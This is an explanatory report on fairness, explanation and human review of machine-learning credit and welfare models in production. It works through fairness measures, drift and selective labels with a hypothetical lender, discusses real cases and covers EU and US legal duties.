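# Fairness, explanation and human intervention when machine learning models are used in production

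## What changes when a model starts making real decisions

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from past examples. The resulting model takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will repay or that a benefit claim contains a mistake. Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use these predictions to make decisions about people. Before release, developers try the model on a test set, which consists of past cases with known outcomes that were held back from training. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) points out that nobody can specify the correct answer for every input, so a test can show only that a model works well enough on average on some particular data.

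The production environment consists of the live systems in which a model's outputs affect real people. Average accuracy is no longer enough there. The organisation also has to treat groups fairly, above all protected groups. These are people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The organisation has to be able to account for each decision to the person affected and to those who review it, which is called explicability. It also needs human intervention, in which a person with authority and information examines an automated decision and can change it. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019, brought the term explicability into AI policy. The guidelines list it as one of four principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm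 and fairness.

Consumer credit is a good example of what changes when a model moves from testing to production, because lenders keep records and regulators sometimes publish what they find in them. The worked figures below are for a hypothetical lender.

### A hypothetical lender on the day of release

The lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Suppose that 80% of the applicants in group A and 75% of those in group B would repay, though no real lender could know this. These percentages are the groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group for whom the outcome being predicted is true. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

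| Each month | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 6,400 | 1,500 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 5,760 | 1,350 |
| Would not repay | 1,600 | 500 |
| Would not repay, but the model approves | 480 | 150 |
| All approvals | 6,240 | 1,500 |
| Selection rate | 78% | 75% |
| Would repay, but the model refuses | 640 | 150 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, which here is 75/78, or 0.96. A ratio below 0.8 fails the US "four-fifths" rule of thumb, so this lender passes by a wide margin.

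Equalized odds, a different standard, requires groups to have equal true positive rates (the share approved among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (the share approved among those who would not). The lender meets it exactly, with rates of 90% and 30% for every group. Its selection rates still differ, because a group with base rate *b* has a selection rate of 0.9*b* + 0.3(1 − *b*), or 0.3 + 0.6*b*. A five-point difference in the base rate therefore produces a three-point difference in the selection rate.

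So a gap in approvals does not by itself prove that a model errs more often against one group. A low approval rate may simply reflect lower creditworthiness, as *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes in its audit of a US online lender with fully automated approvals and pricing. The ratio is still practical because the lender can compute it on the day it issues the decisions, whereas checking equalized odds requires knowing who would have repaid.

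### From application to score

An applicant from group B enters her income, her job and the amount she wants to borrow. The lender's system fetches her record from a credit bureau and converts the raw entries into features, the values the model uses, such as her debt-to-income ratio or whether she has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The model calculates a score from these features.

Any of these steps can go wrong even when the model hasn't changed. On March 17, 2022, the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a scoring server, which then calculated some features from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until April 8. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2025), found that Equifax had put "test code" into a production environment. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and thousands may have got worse credit terms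 as a result. A lender's test set could not have revealed the error, because its features were calculated earlier with the old code. The lender's model would also have kept working. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, note that models tolerate unexpected inputs better than traditional software does and may go on making predictions from corrupted data, such as a feature whose unit changes from feet to yards.

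Drift is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to the outcome, that alters a model's behaviour. If the lender starts to advertise on a website for students, more people with short credit histories will apply. Engineers call this data drift. If rents rise, and people with the same income and debts now default more often than before, the relationship between the data and the outcome has changed, which is called concept drift. Either kind can affect one group much more than the other while barely changing average accuracy. Fairness drift is a change over time in the gap between groups on a chosen fairness measure, and a lender will find it only if it measures the groups separately.

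Sometimes the operator changes the population by applying the model to new people. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed a live model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates the risk of suicidal behaviour. During its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. From February 2021, after the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader set of patients, the median was 136. Among the original set it was only 22. A lender makes a similar change when it offers its product in a new region.

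### From score to decision

A score leads to a decision only once someone picks a cut-off, and that choice is largely commercial. Banks set cut-offs to suit their appetite for risk, according to *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter in the examiners' manual of the FDIC, a US bank regulator. When managers raise the cut-off to reduce losses, both of the model's error rates change, and they may change by different amounts in the two groups because the groups' scores may cluster at different points. The lender's 90% and 30% hold at one cut-off, and testing the model there reveals little about its error rates at another.

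Amsterdam tested a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, sending any with a risk score above 0.56 to an investigator. More than half the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's own staff had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the model flagged too many people, and too many of them wrongly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* attributes this to a cut-off that was probably too low, which the city could easily have raised. Before the pilot, the developers had corrected the model because it wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. In live use, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, which is harder to explain. The city shelved the project in November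 2023.

Business rules may also decide a case before the model's score is used. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that closed the case, the office alleges that until June 2023 the company automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. Earnest denies all the allegations of wrongdoing. This "knockout rule" ran at the first stage, before any assessment of ability to repay. A fairness test of the risk score would have left out every applicant the rule removed.

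Many lenders have a person review cases near the cut-off, and the reviewer may override the model. The FDIC describes lenders that use two scores and have a grey area when an applicant passes one cut-off but fails the other. The Massachusetts office alleges that, until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model on both approvals and prices, with no written policy on exceptions and no practice of recording them, and that some applicants with similar finances got different results. Because applicants receive the underwriter's decision, testing only the model's outputs would miss these differences.

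US law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons. Lenders commonly supply these as reason codes, which are short standard statements of a main factor in the decision. Earnest's staff allegedly chose theirs from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the educational variables in the company's models, such as the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. When the true reason was missing, they allegedly picked another. Evaluating the model on a test set would not reveal these errors, because its score doesn't depend on the reasons applicants are given.

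### Outcomes that arrive late or never

When the lender approves the applicant, it does not yet know whether that was the right decision. FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months. A lender that uses the same period has to wait two years to learn the full outcome of any loan, and the hypothetical lender will decide 240,000 more applications in that time.

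If the model refuses an applicant, the lender never learns whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the online lending platform LendingClub, with 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications, so repayment is unknown for 86% of the cases. The hypothetical lender approves a far larger share of applicants, but it still refuses 2,260 people a month, of whom 790 would have repaid.

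Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a lender checking fairness by the gap in true positive rates between groups will always get zero if it uses only accepted applicants. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the share of good payers who got a loan is 100% in each group. The figure would still be 100% if the model began refusing half the good payers in group B.

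Lenders can see whether approved borrowers repay, but comparing repayment rates between groups can mislead. In the example, 92.3% of approved borrowers in group A repay, and 90% in group B. The model makes errors at identical rates in both groups, and the difference comes entirely from the base rates, but a manager could take it as a sign that the model is lenient towards group B. Coots and colleagues warn that default rates among borrowers can differ between groups even when a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and applies one threshold to all, a problem they call inframarginality.

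Lenders have long used a method called reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, based on the behaviour of accepted ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, which found that the assumption behind the method holds only under narrow conditions. Errors in these estimates matter more when the lender refuses more people. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion in a group's estimated base rate equals the group's refusal rate multiplied by the average error on its refused applicants.

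The lender refuses 500 people in group B, a quarter of the group, and 30% of them would repay. Suppose its analysts get the figure for group A right but estimate 50% for group B. That 20-point error on a quarter of the group adds five points to group B's estimated base rate, which hides the real difference between the groups. It also lowers group B's apparent true positive rate from 90% to 84%, because the 1,350 good payers who were approved are now counted out of an estimated 1,600. Equal treatment would then look like discrimination, and an error in the other direction could hide real discrimination.

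The lender can address this directly by approving a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse and waiting to see who repays. This is expensive because about 65 of every 100 such loans in the example would default, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the lender.

### Decisions that become training data

The lender eventually retrains its model on recent cases, but it only has outcomes for the ones the old model approved. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data that it or its successor later learns from.

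When the model wrongly approves someone, the default is recorded and can be used to train the next model, but a wrong refusal leaves no record of whether the applicant would have repaid. If the model underrates people in group B with short credit histories, few of them will appear in the new training data, and the retrained model will have little basis for scoring them differently. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, and a test set drawn from the same approvals will not reveal the error.

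*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts feedback loops in automated decisions into five types. It discusses a speech recogniser that ends up with only native speakers as users. All its new data then come from native speakers, so it may become even more skewed towards them, and the problem is hard to detect from the data it collects.

A model can also reproduce earlier human judgements. According to the Massachusetts office, Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which the office calls arbitrary. Amsterdam trained its welfare model on past investigations, so if caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model would have learned that bias.

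### How one risk hides another

The refusal in our applicant's letter resulted from a bureau feed, a feature calculation, a particular version of the model, a cut-off, and perhaps a rule, an underwriter or both. An explanation of the score covers only part of that process. Nobody can reconstruct the rest unless the lender has kept the exact data, versions and settings behind the decision.

The reviewer is in a weak position too. Spending fifteen minutes on every refusal would take this lender 565 hours a month, so most refusals will get less time than that or none. Reviewers also see one file at a time, which makes it hard to notice unfairness that shows up across thousands of decisions. Suppose a faulty feed adds missed payments to the records of people in group B. The reviewer sees a low score and the words "below cut-off", and the file looks ordinary because the model refuses about a quarter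 of group B anyway. If the file had shown a missed payment as the main factor, the reviewer could have checked the payment against a bank statement, and might have gone to the engineers after the third such file. If the applicant's letter had included the same information, she could have checked the payment herself.

Something close to this happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities began using a risk model in 2013 to select childcare benefit claims for investigation. The model gave claimants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score, and payments stopped as soon as a claim was selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the civil servants who then investigated the families had no access to the information behind the scores. They could check a family's paperwork for errors but could not see that nationality had contributed to its selection.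 A list of the main factors behind each score would have shown this in the first file. The parents received no meaningful information about their scores either, so they could not contest them.

Earnest's staff allegedly could not see why the model had refused some applications either. When the software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to guess at one "without insight" into the model's grounds, and the applicant was given that guess.

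## Setting the requirements before release

Before the lender releases its model, it has to decide what the model must achieve and what would count as failure. It records the system and its purpose, rates the risk and identifies its legal duties. It then chooses a fairness measure and a tolerance, names an owner, and writes down what would stop the release. The order matters because the purpose determines which laws apply, and the laws limit how the lender may correct an unfair model.

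Teams should set these requirements before anyone sees the test results. A team that has worked on a model for a year will find reasons to accept a six-point gap between groups if nobody has agreed on a limit of three. The European Union's AI Act requires testing of the systems it classes as high-risk against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the current text reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

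### Describing the system and rating its risk

The record should describe the whole decision, including the cut-off, the business rules and the reviewers, since any of these can cause an unfair refusal. The lender might record that the system decides applications for personal loans of up to $20,000, uses the application form and one credit bureau's file, and predicts serious delinquency within 24 months. The lender would also list the cut-off, every rule that can lead to a refusal before the model runs, and which cases go to an underwriter.

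The entry should name untested uses, such as setting interest rates. Someone will probably propose one of them later, and the entry will show that it needs a new assessment. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model, for example, produced far more false alarms when the hospital applied it to a broader group of patients.

A system's risk rating determines how much testing and review it gets. The AI Act lists criteria that are useful for setting this rating, although their purpose is to guide the European Commission when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list. They include how far the system acts without a person who can override it, how many people it could harm, and whether the harm could fall mainly on one group. They also include whether people can realistically opt out, how much power the organisation has over them, and how easily it can reverse the outcome.

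The lender's model rates high on this list. It decides 10,000 applications a month, mostly without human review, and refuses 790 people who would have repaid. An applicant can try another lender, but that lender may use the same bureau file. The lender can reverse a wrong refusal quickly if somebody notices it, though by then the applicant may have lost the car she wanted. A model that sorts the lender's incoming post would rate low, because a clerk can forward a misdirected letter. Banking supervisors ask for a similar judgement, which they call materiality.

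### Duties and dates under the EU AI Act

Suppose the lender also makes loans in Ireland, so the AI Act applies to it. A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law requires an outside body to assess, as with some lifts and medical devices. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entry on essential services includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not systems for detecting financial fraud.

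Some systems with a listed use can be exempt from the classification, for instance if they only perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Credit scoring counts as profiling because it uses personal data to evaluate someone's finances automatically.

It is less clear whether every kind of credit counts. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat mortgages and basic bank accounts as essential services, but not premium credit cards. A personal loan falls somewhere between these. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's own entry on creditworthiness makes no exception for particular kinds of loan, so the lender should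 treat its model as high-risk.

The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. If it buys one, the vendor is the provider and has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, and document how accurate the system is for particular groups.

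As the deployer, the lender must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with enough competence and authority, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose, such as deciding loan applications with a model it bought for targeting advertisements.

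Deployers of credit-scoring systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment describes the decision process, the groups it may affect, the specific harms they face, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. Much of this is already in the lender's own record, so it makes sense to write the assessment and the record together. The lender must then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

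To compare groups, the lender needs to know who belongs to them, but EU law gives special protection to data such as ethnicity and health. The Act used to let only providers of high-risk systems process these data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the permission to deployers, on the ground that their actions can cause bias too. The lender may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

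The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market by its date comes under the rules only if it changes substantially afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A lender that releases its model now may therefore have no high-risk duties until it redesigns the model. Keeping the required records from the start would still be wise, because the lender cannot easily recreate them later.

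### Unintentional discrimination in US law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than another, without adequate justification. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still have a disparate impact if it uses her college or postcode. During 2026 the federal government withdrew from much of the law on disparate impact, but its rules against disparate treatment remain.

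In lending, the main federal statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB implements through Regulation B. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. The CFPB's new version, in effect since July 21, 2026, states that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

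The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued, arguing that the statute does permit such claims. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal, probably as far as the Supreme Court.

In employment, disparate impact has a firmer basis, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) nevertheless concluded that the law is unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets it. The opinion covers the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has treated both parts of the statute as enforceable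 for many years. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they also objected that the department relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The department's opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not repeal the statute or bind the courts.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 in its agenda. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. An employer that relies on the guidelines should check whether the rescission is final.

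State law has become more important as a result. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules for lenders, and Massachusetts pursued Earnest over its student loans. Mondaq warned lenders in April 2026 not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they could still be liable under many state laws and the federal Fair Housing Act.

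Some states have also passed laws on AI in employment, which would matter if the lender used a model to screen its own job applicants. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 1, 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect. The law also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. A Connecticut law that takes effect on October 1, 2027 requires written notice to applicants and employees. Employers there will not be able to defend themselves by blaming the tool, but a court may consider evidence that they tested for bias. New York City already requires annual bias audits of hiring tools.

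A lender that operates nationally would be unwise to measure only what federal agencies currently enforce, because it needs the other figures for state regulators and would have to start measuring again if the court restored the old rule. However, the federal position affects which corrections are legally safe, because giving two groups different cut-offs means treating them differently on purpose.

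### Choosing a fairness measure

The lender should first decide which mistake does the most harm. In credit, that mistake is refusing someone who would have repaid, so the natural measure is the true positive rate in each group. In Amsterdam's welfare system, the main harm was a needless investigation, so the city had reason to compare how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group.

The quality of the outcome data matters too. Repayment is a fairly objective outcome, but a label such as "investigation worthy" records a caseworker's opinion. If caseworkers were harsher on one group, error rates based on their labels would make a biased model look accurate. Comparing selection rates may then be more informative.

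| Measure | Question for the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Do groups receive loans at similar rates? | Ignores who would repay |
| True positive rates | Do good payers have the same chance in each group? | Requires outcomes for refused applicants |
| Equalized odds | Are both error rates the same in each group? | Conflicts with calibration when base rates differ |
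| Calibration | Does a given score mean the same risk in each group? | Allows unequal error rates |

If a model is calibrated, about 90% of the people it gives a 90% chance of repayment will repay, whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that a model generally can't satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ between groups, though the lender might reasonably want both as minimum standards. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) restates this result.

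For example, suppose a different model gives every applicant one of two scores. In both groups, 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would repay, so the scores are calibrated. As before, 80% of one group and 75% of the other would repay overall. The lender approves only high scorers.

| Of every 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 80 | 70 |
| High scorers who would repay | 72 | 63 |
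| Low scorers | 20 | 30 |
| Low scorers who would repay | 8 | 12 |
| True positive rate | 72 of 80, or 90% | 63 of 75, or 84% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 20, or 40% | 7 of 25, or 28% |

Good payers in group B are now more likely to be refused than good payers in the other group, even though each score means the same thing in both groups. Group B has more low scorers because its base rate of repayment is lower, and some of those low scorers would have repaid.

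The lender's actual model shows the same conflict from the other side. Call a group's base rate *b*, its true positive rate *T* and its false positive rate *F*. Among approved applicants, the number who default for each one who repays is

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*F* / *T*).

The model has the same *T* (90%) and *F* (30%) in both groups. Among approved applicants, the formula gives one default for every 12 repayments in group A, where the base rate is 80%, and one for every nine in group B, where it is 75%. An approved applicant is therefore more likely to default in group B. The two ratios can match only if the base rates are equal or *F* is zero, so that no approved applicant defaults. For refused applicants, the ratios can match only if the base rates are equal or *T* is 100%. When base rates differ, a model with the same *T* and *F* in both groups can therefore match both sets of ratios only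 if it makes no mistakes.

So the lender has to choose between calibration and equal true positive rates. A single cut-off on a calibrated score treats people of equal estimated risk equally, and it doesn't require the lender to consider anyone's group. The argument for equal true positive rates is that a reliable borrower shouldn't have a worse chance of getting a loan because other members of her group default more often. Neither argument is decisive, and more data won't settle the choice. This lender gives priority to true positive rates because it most wants to prevent harm to applicants who are wrongly refused. It will still measure calibration, because a large difference between groups may mean that the model misjudges one of them.

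### The four-fifths rule

The lender should also set a limit for the selection-rate ratio, because it can calculate that ratio immediately. The four-fifths rule provides a limit that is easy to check and that regulators, lawyers and managers recognise.

The four-fifths rule is a weak standard of fairness, though. Suppose the lender's model still approves 90% of good payers in group A but only 73.2% in group B, with everything else unchanged. It would refuse 402 good payers in group B each month instead of 150, yet it would pass because group B's selection rate would be 62.4%, exactly four-fifths of group A's 78%.

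A fair model can fail the rule when a group is small. Suppose a third group sends 20 applications a month and has the same 78% chance of approval as group A. The ratio falls below 0.8 whenever the model approves 12 or fewer of them, which happens by chance in about 5% of months. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is nearly 50%.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises fixed thresholds for both failings and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. For large groups, a Wald test compares the observed gap with the variation expected by chance. For small groups, Ferrara uses Bayesian inference and identifies the sizes at which unfairness cannot be detected. It is better to report a group that small as unmeasured than to say it passed.

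In a large sample, a statistical test can flag even a minor difference. The lender's three-point gap in selection rates is about 2.8 times its standard error, so a conventional test would flag it, even though the gap comes entirely from differences in base rates. The lender therefore needs a test to rule out chance and a tolerance to decide whether a real difference is large enough to matter.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the lender counts. In Narla's study, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. But the model flagged fewer than 4% of people in any quarter, so the ratio would be about 0.98 if the lender counted approvals instead. Narla also notes that the four-fifths rule comes from employment guidance and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never adopted it. The lender can still use the ratio as a warning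 sign, but it should set its own threshold and report the underlying rates.

### Group-specific cut-offs

If a model fails its fairness requirement, the quickest correction is to give each group its own cut-off. This is post-processing, which changes the model's outputs without retraining it, so it works even on a vendor's model that the lender cannot inspect. Separate cut-offs can also correct for a biased score. If people in group B who score 70 repay as often as people in group A who score 75, a single cut-off of 75 is stricter for group B.

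The objections are serious. The lender must know each applicant's group when it decides, and two people with identical scores may get different answers because they belong to different groups. In the United States this would probably count as disparate treatment if the groups were defined by race or sex.

Separate cut-offs may also require the lender to decide some cases at random. To achieve equalized odds with the two-score model above, it could randomly refuse about 4% of group A's high scorers and randomly approve about 14% of group B's low scorers. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of about 86% and a false positive rate of about 38%. But the lender would have no good explanation to give the high scorers in group A whom it refused.

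ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the widely used open-source toolkit Fairlearn, chooses group-specific thresholds and can randomise in this way. Narla initially got different results from identical runs because the tool's random seed was not fixed. A lender that did not fix the seed would not be able to reproduce its decisions.

### When post-processing helps

Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school admissions, consumer and farm lending, healthcare and education. Two of them use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. Narla trained three standard models in each evaluation, then compared the groups before and after applying the tool. Five evaluations applied it to all three models and the other three evaluations to two models, which gave 21 pairs of model and domain.

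The main measure was the demographic parity difference, the gap in positive prediction rates between the most and least favoured groups. Researchers often accept a gap below 0.1, or ten percentage points.

| Gap before the constraint | Pairs | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The constraint usually helped when the gap was large and usually did harm when the gap was already small. In farm lending, for instance, one model's gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because five of the nine successes in the top row come from the duplicated law school data and the bottom row has only four pairs.

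In nine of the 21 pairs, the constrained model never met the 0.1 convention. These were all three models for criminal justice, all three for income, one for healthcare and two for education. Some of these models still improved. One income model's gap fell from 0.290 to 0.193, which an auditor might record as a success even though 0.193 is nearly twice the convention.

Part of the problem was measurement, because very small groups determined the reported gap. The criminal justice test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the constraint narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 pairs that had started above 0.2. But five of the six models for criminal justice and income still had gaps above 0.1.

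Random forests had a different problem because these models can fit their training data almost perfectly. Narla had chosen their thresholds on that data, where they looked far more accurate than they were. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the education model's gap fell to 0.007 and the healthcare model's to 0.037. Anyone using such a tool should choose the thresholds on data the model has not seen.

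The consumer lending result is the most relevant to our lender. With the constraint, the ratio between the poorest and richest borrowers fell from 2.8 to 0.97, but the model reached this parity by flagging far more people, rich and poor. It predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, when only 20% of borrowers in the data had defaulted. The constraint may not be the only cause, because the tool also changed what the model was optimising, and the study didn't separate the two effects. Still, a lender that looked only at the ratio would have approved a change that, applied to all 1.3 million loans, would refuse hundreds of thousands more people.

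### The owner and the conditions for release

One named person should be responsible for the requirements and have the authority to delay the launch. This could be the lender's head of credit risk, but should not be a sales manager whose bonus depends on loan volume. Someone outside the team that built the model should check the results.

The tolerance has to be larger than the error in the lender's estimate of the gap between groups. Suppose the lender approved a random 5% of the applicants its previous model would have refused. If that model refused people at similar rates, a year of sampling would yield about 300 loans in group B and 1,060 in group A. The lender could then estimate the gap in true positive rates to within about 1.7 points, which is precise enough to check a limit of three points but not a limit of one. Each loan's outcome is known only after two years, so the sampling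 has to start long before the lender needs the estimate.

The lender sets a lower limit of 0.90 for the selection-rate ratio. It expects a ratio of 0.96, and chance would rarely move a month's figure by more than 0.03. If the ratio fell to 0.90 while the base rates and false positive rates stayed the same, the model would approve only about 84% of good payers in group B.

| Requirement | What stops the release |
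|---|---|
| Equal treatment of good payers | True positive rates differ by more than 3 points |
| Similar selection rates | The ratio is below 0.90 and nobody has explained why |
| Reliable group figures | A protected group is too small to measure and the lender has no plan to collect more data |
| Explicability | Any refusal in a sample of 200 lacks a specific and accurate reason |
| Human intervention | Reviewers cannot see the main factors or cannot change the decision |
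| Lineage | The lender cannot reproduce every decision in a sample of 50 |

The lender's model meets the first two conditions, with a gap of zero and a ratio of 0.96. The two-score model has a six-point gap, so it would fail the first condition by three points. Its developers could look for information that better identifies good payers in group B, or for another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. If they find neither, the owner can refuse the release or grant an exception. An exception should be in writing, with the reasons, the owner's signature and an expiry date, so the next reviewer can see who accepted the gap and why.

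## Monitoring fairness after release

The lender's model met its fairness limits at release, but it can break them a year later even if nobody has changed the code, the cut-off or the business rules, because the applicants and the economy will have changed.

In Cook County, Illinois, the fairness of property tax can change even while the assessor's valuations stay frozen, because house prices keep moving. A fair system would assess every home at the same fraction of its market value. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measures departures from this with a slope, which is zero when assessments are fair in this sense and negative when the county over-assesses cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs the slope was −0.46 in 2017. By 2022 prices had nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods but had risen by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Before the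 county changed any valuations, the slope had improved to −0.38 because the old assessments of cheap homes were now lower relative to their prices.

The county's new machine learning system reached these suburbs in 2023. Prices stalled that year in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new valuations were too high there, and the slope did not improve. The same system had removed about half of the bias against cheap homes in Chicago in 2021. An auditor who looked at only one of the two areas would therefore have reached a different conclusion about the model's fairness depending on which one they chose.

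### What a falling base rate does

A share *b* of a group's applicants would repay, and the model approves a share *T* of them. The rest, 1 − *b*, would not repay, and the model approves a share *F* of those. Adding the two sets of approvals gives

selection rate = *b* × *T* + (1 − *b*) × *F*.

At release, group B's selection rate was 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%. Suppose a large employer closes in a region where many members of group B live, and the group's base rate falls to 50%. Its selection rate becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. Group A's selection rate is still 78%, so the ratio drops from 0.96 to 0.77, which is below both the lender's limit of 0.90 and the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

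Equalized odds, the measure the lender put first, still holds because the model approves 90% of good payers and 30% of defaulters in both groups, as before. Fewer good payers in group B now apply, so the lender refuses 100 of them a month instead of 150.

A quarter of the approved borrowers in group B now default, up from a tenth. A given score in group B also no longer corresponds to the same chance of repayment. For example, an applicant whose score used to mean an 80% chance of repaying had odds of 4:1. The odds for the group as a whole have fallen from 3:1 to 1:1, so hers fall by the same factor of three, to 4:3, or a chance of about 57%.

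### When the error rates change too

The formula always holds, but the example assumed that *T* and *F* stayed the same while *b* fell. That requires the features to keep the same distribution among people who share a group and an outcome. The proportion of good payers in group B may change, but those good payers must have the same mix of features as before, and so must the defaulters.

The table compares this case with two in which the assumption fails.

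| What happens to group B | Base rate | *T* | *F* | Ratio | Good payers refused each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 90% | 30% | 0.96 | 150 |
| Fewer good payers apply | 50% | 90% | 30% | 0.77 | 100 |
| A third of good payers become defaulters but look the same on paper | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0.96 | 100 |
| A changed data feed makes good payers look riskier | 75% | 70% | 30% | 0.77 | 450 |

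Concept drift can turn good payers into defaulters, for example when rents rise. The model still receives the same applications and approves as many of them as before, so the ratio of the groups' approval rates stays at 0.96. But it now approves 60% of group B's defaulters and only 30% of group A's, which is a large breach of equalized odds.

The faulty data feed produces the same ratio as the fall in the base rate but does much more harm, because the lender wrongly refuses 450 people a month instead of 100. A lender that monitored only the ratio could not tell the two cases apart and might blame the economy for its own mistake.

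### Which measures survive a change in base rates

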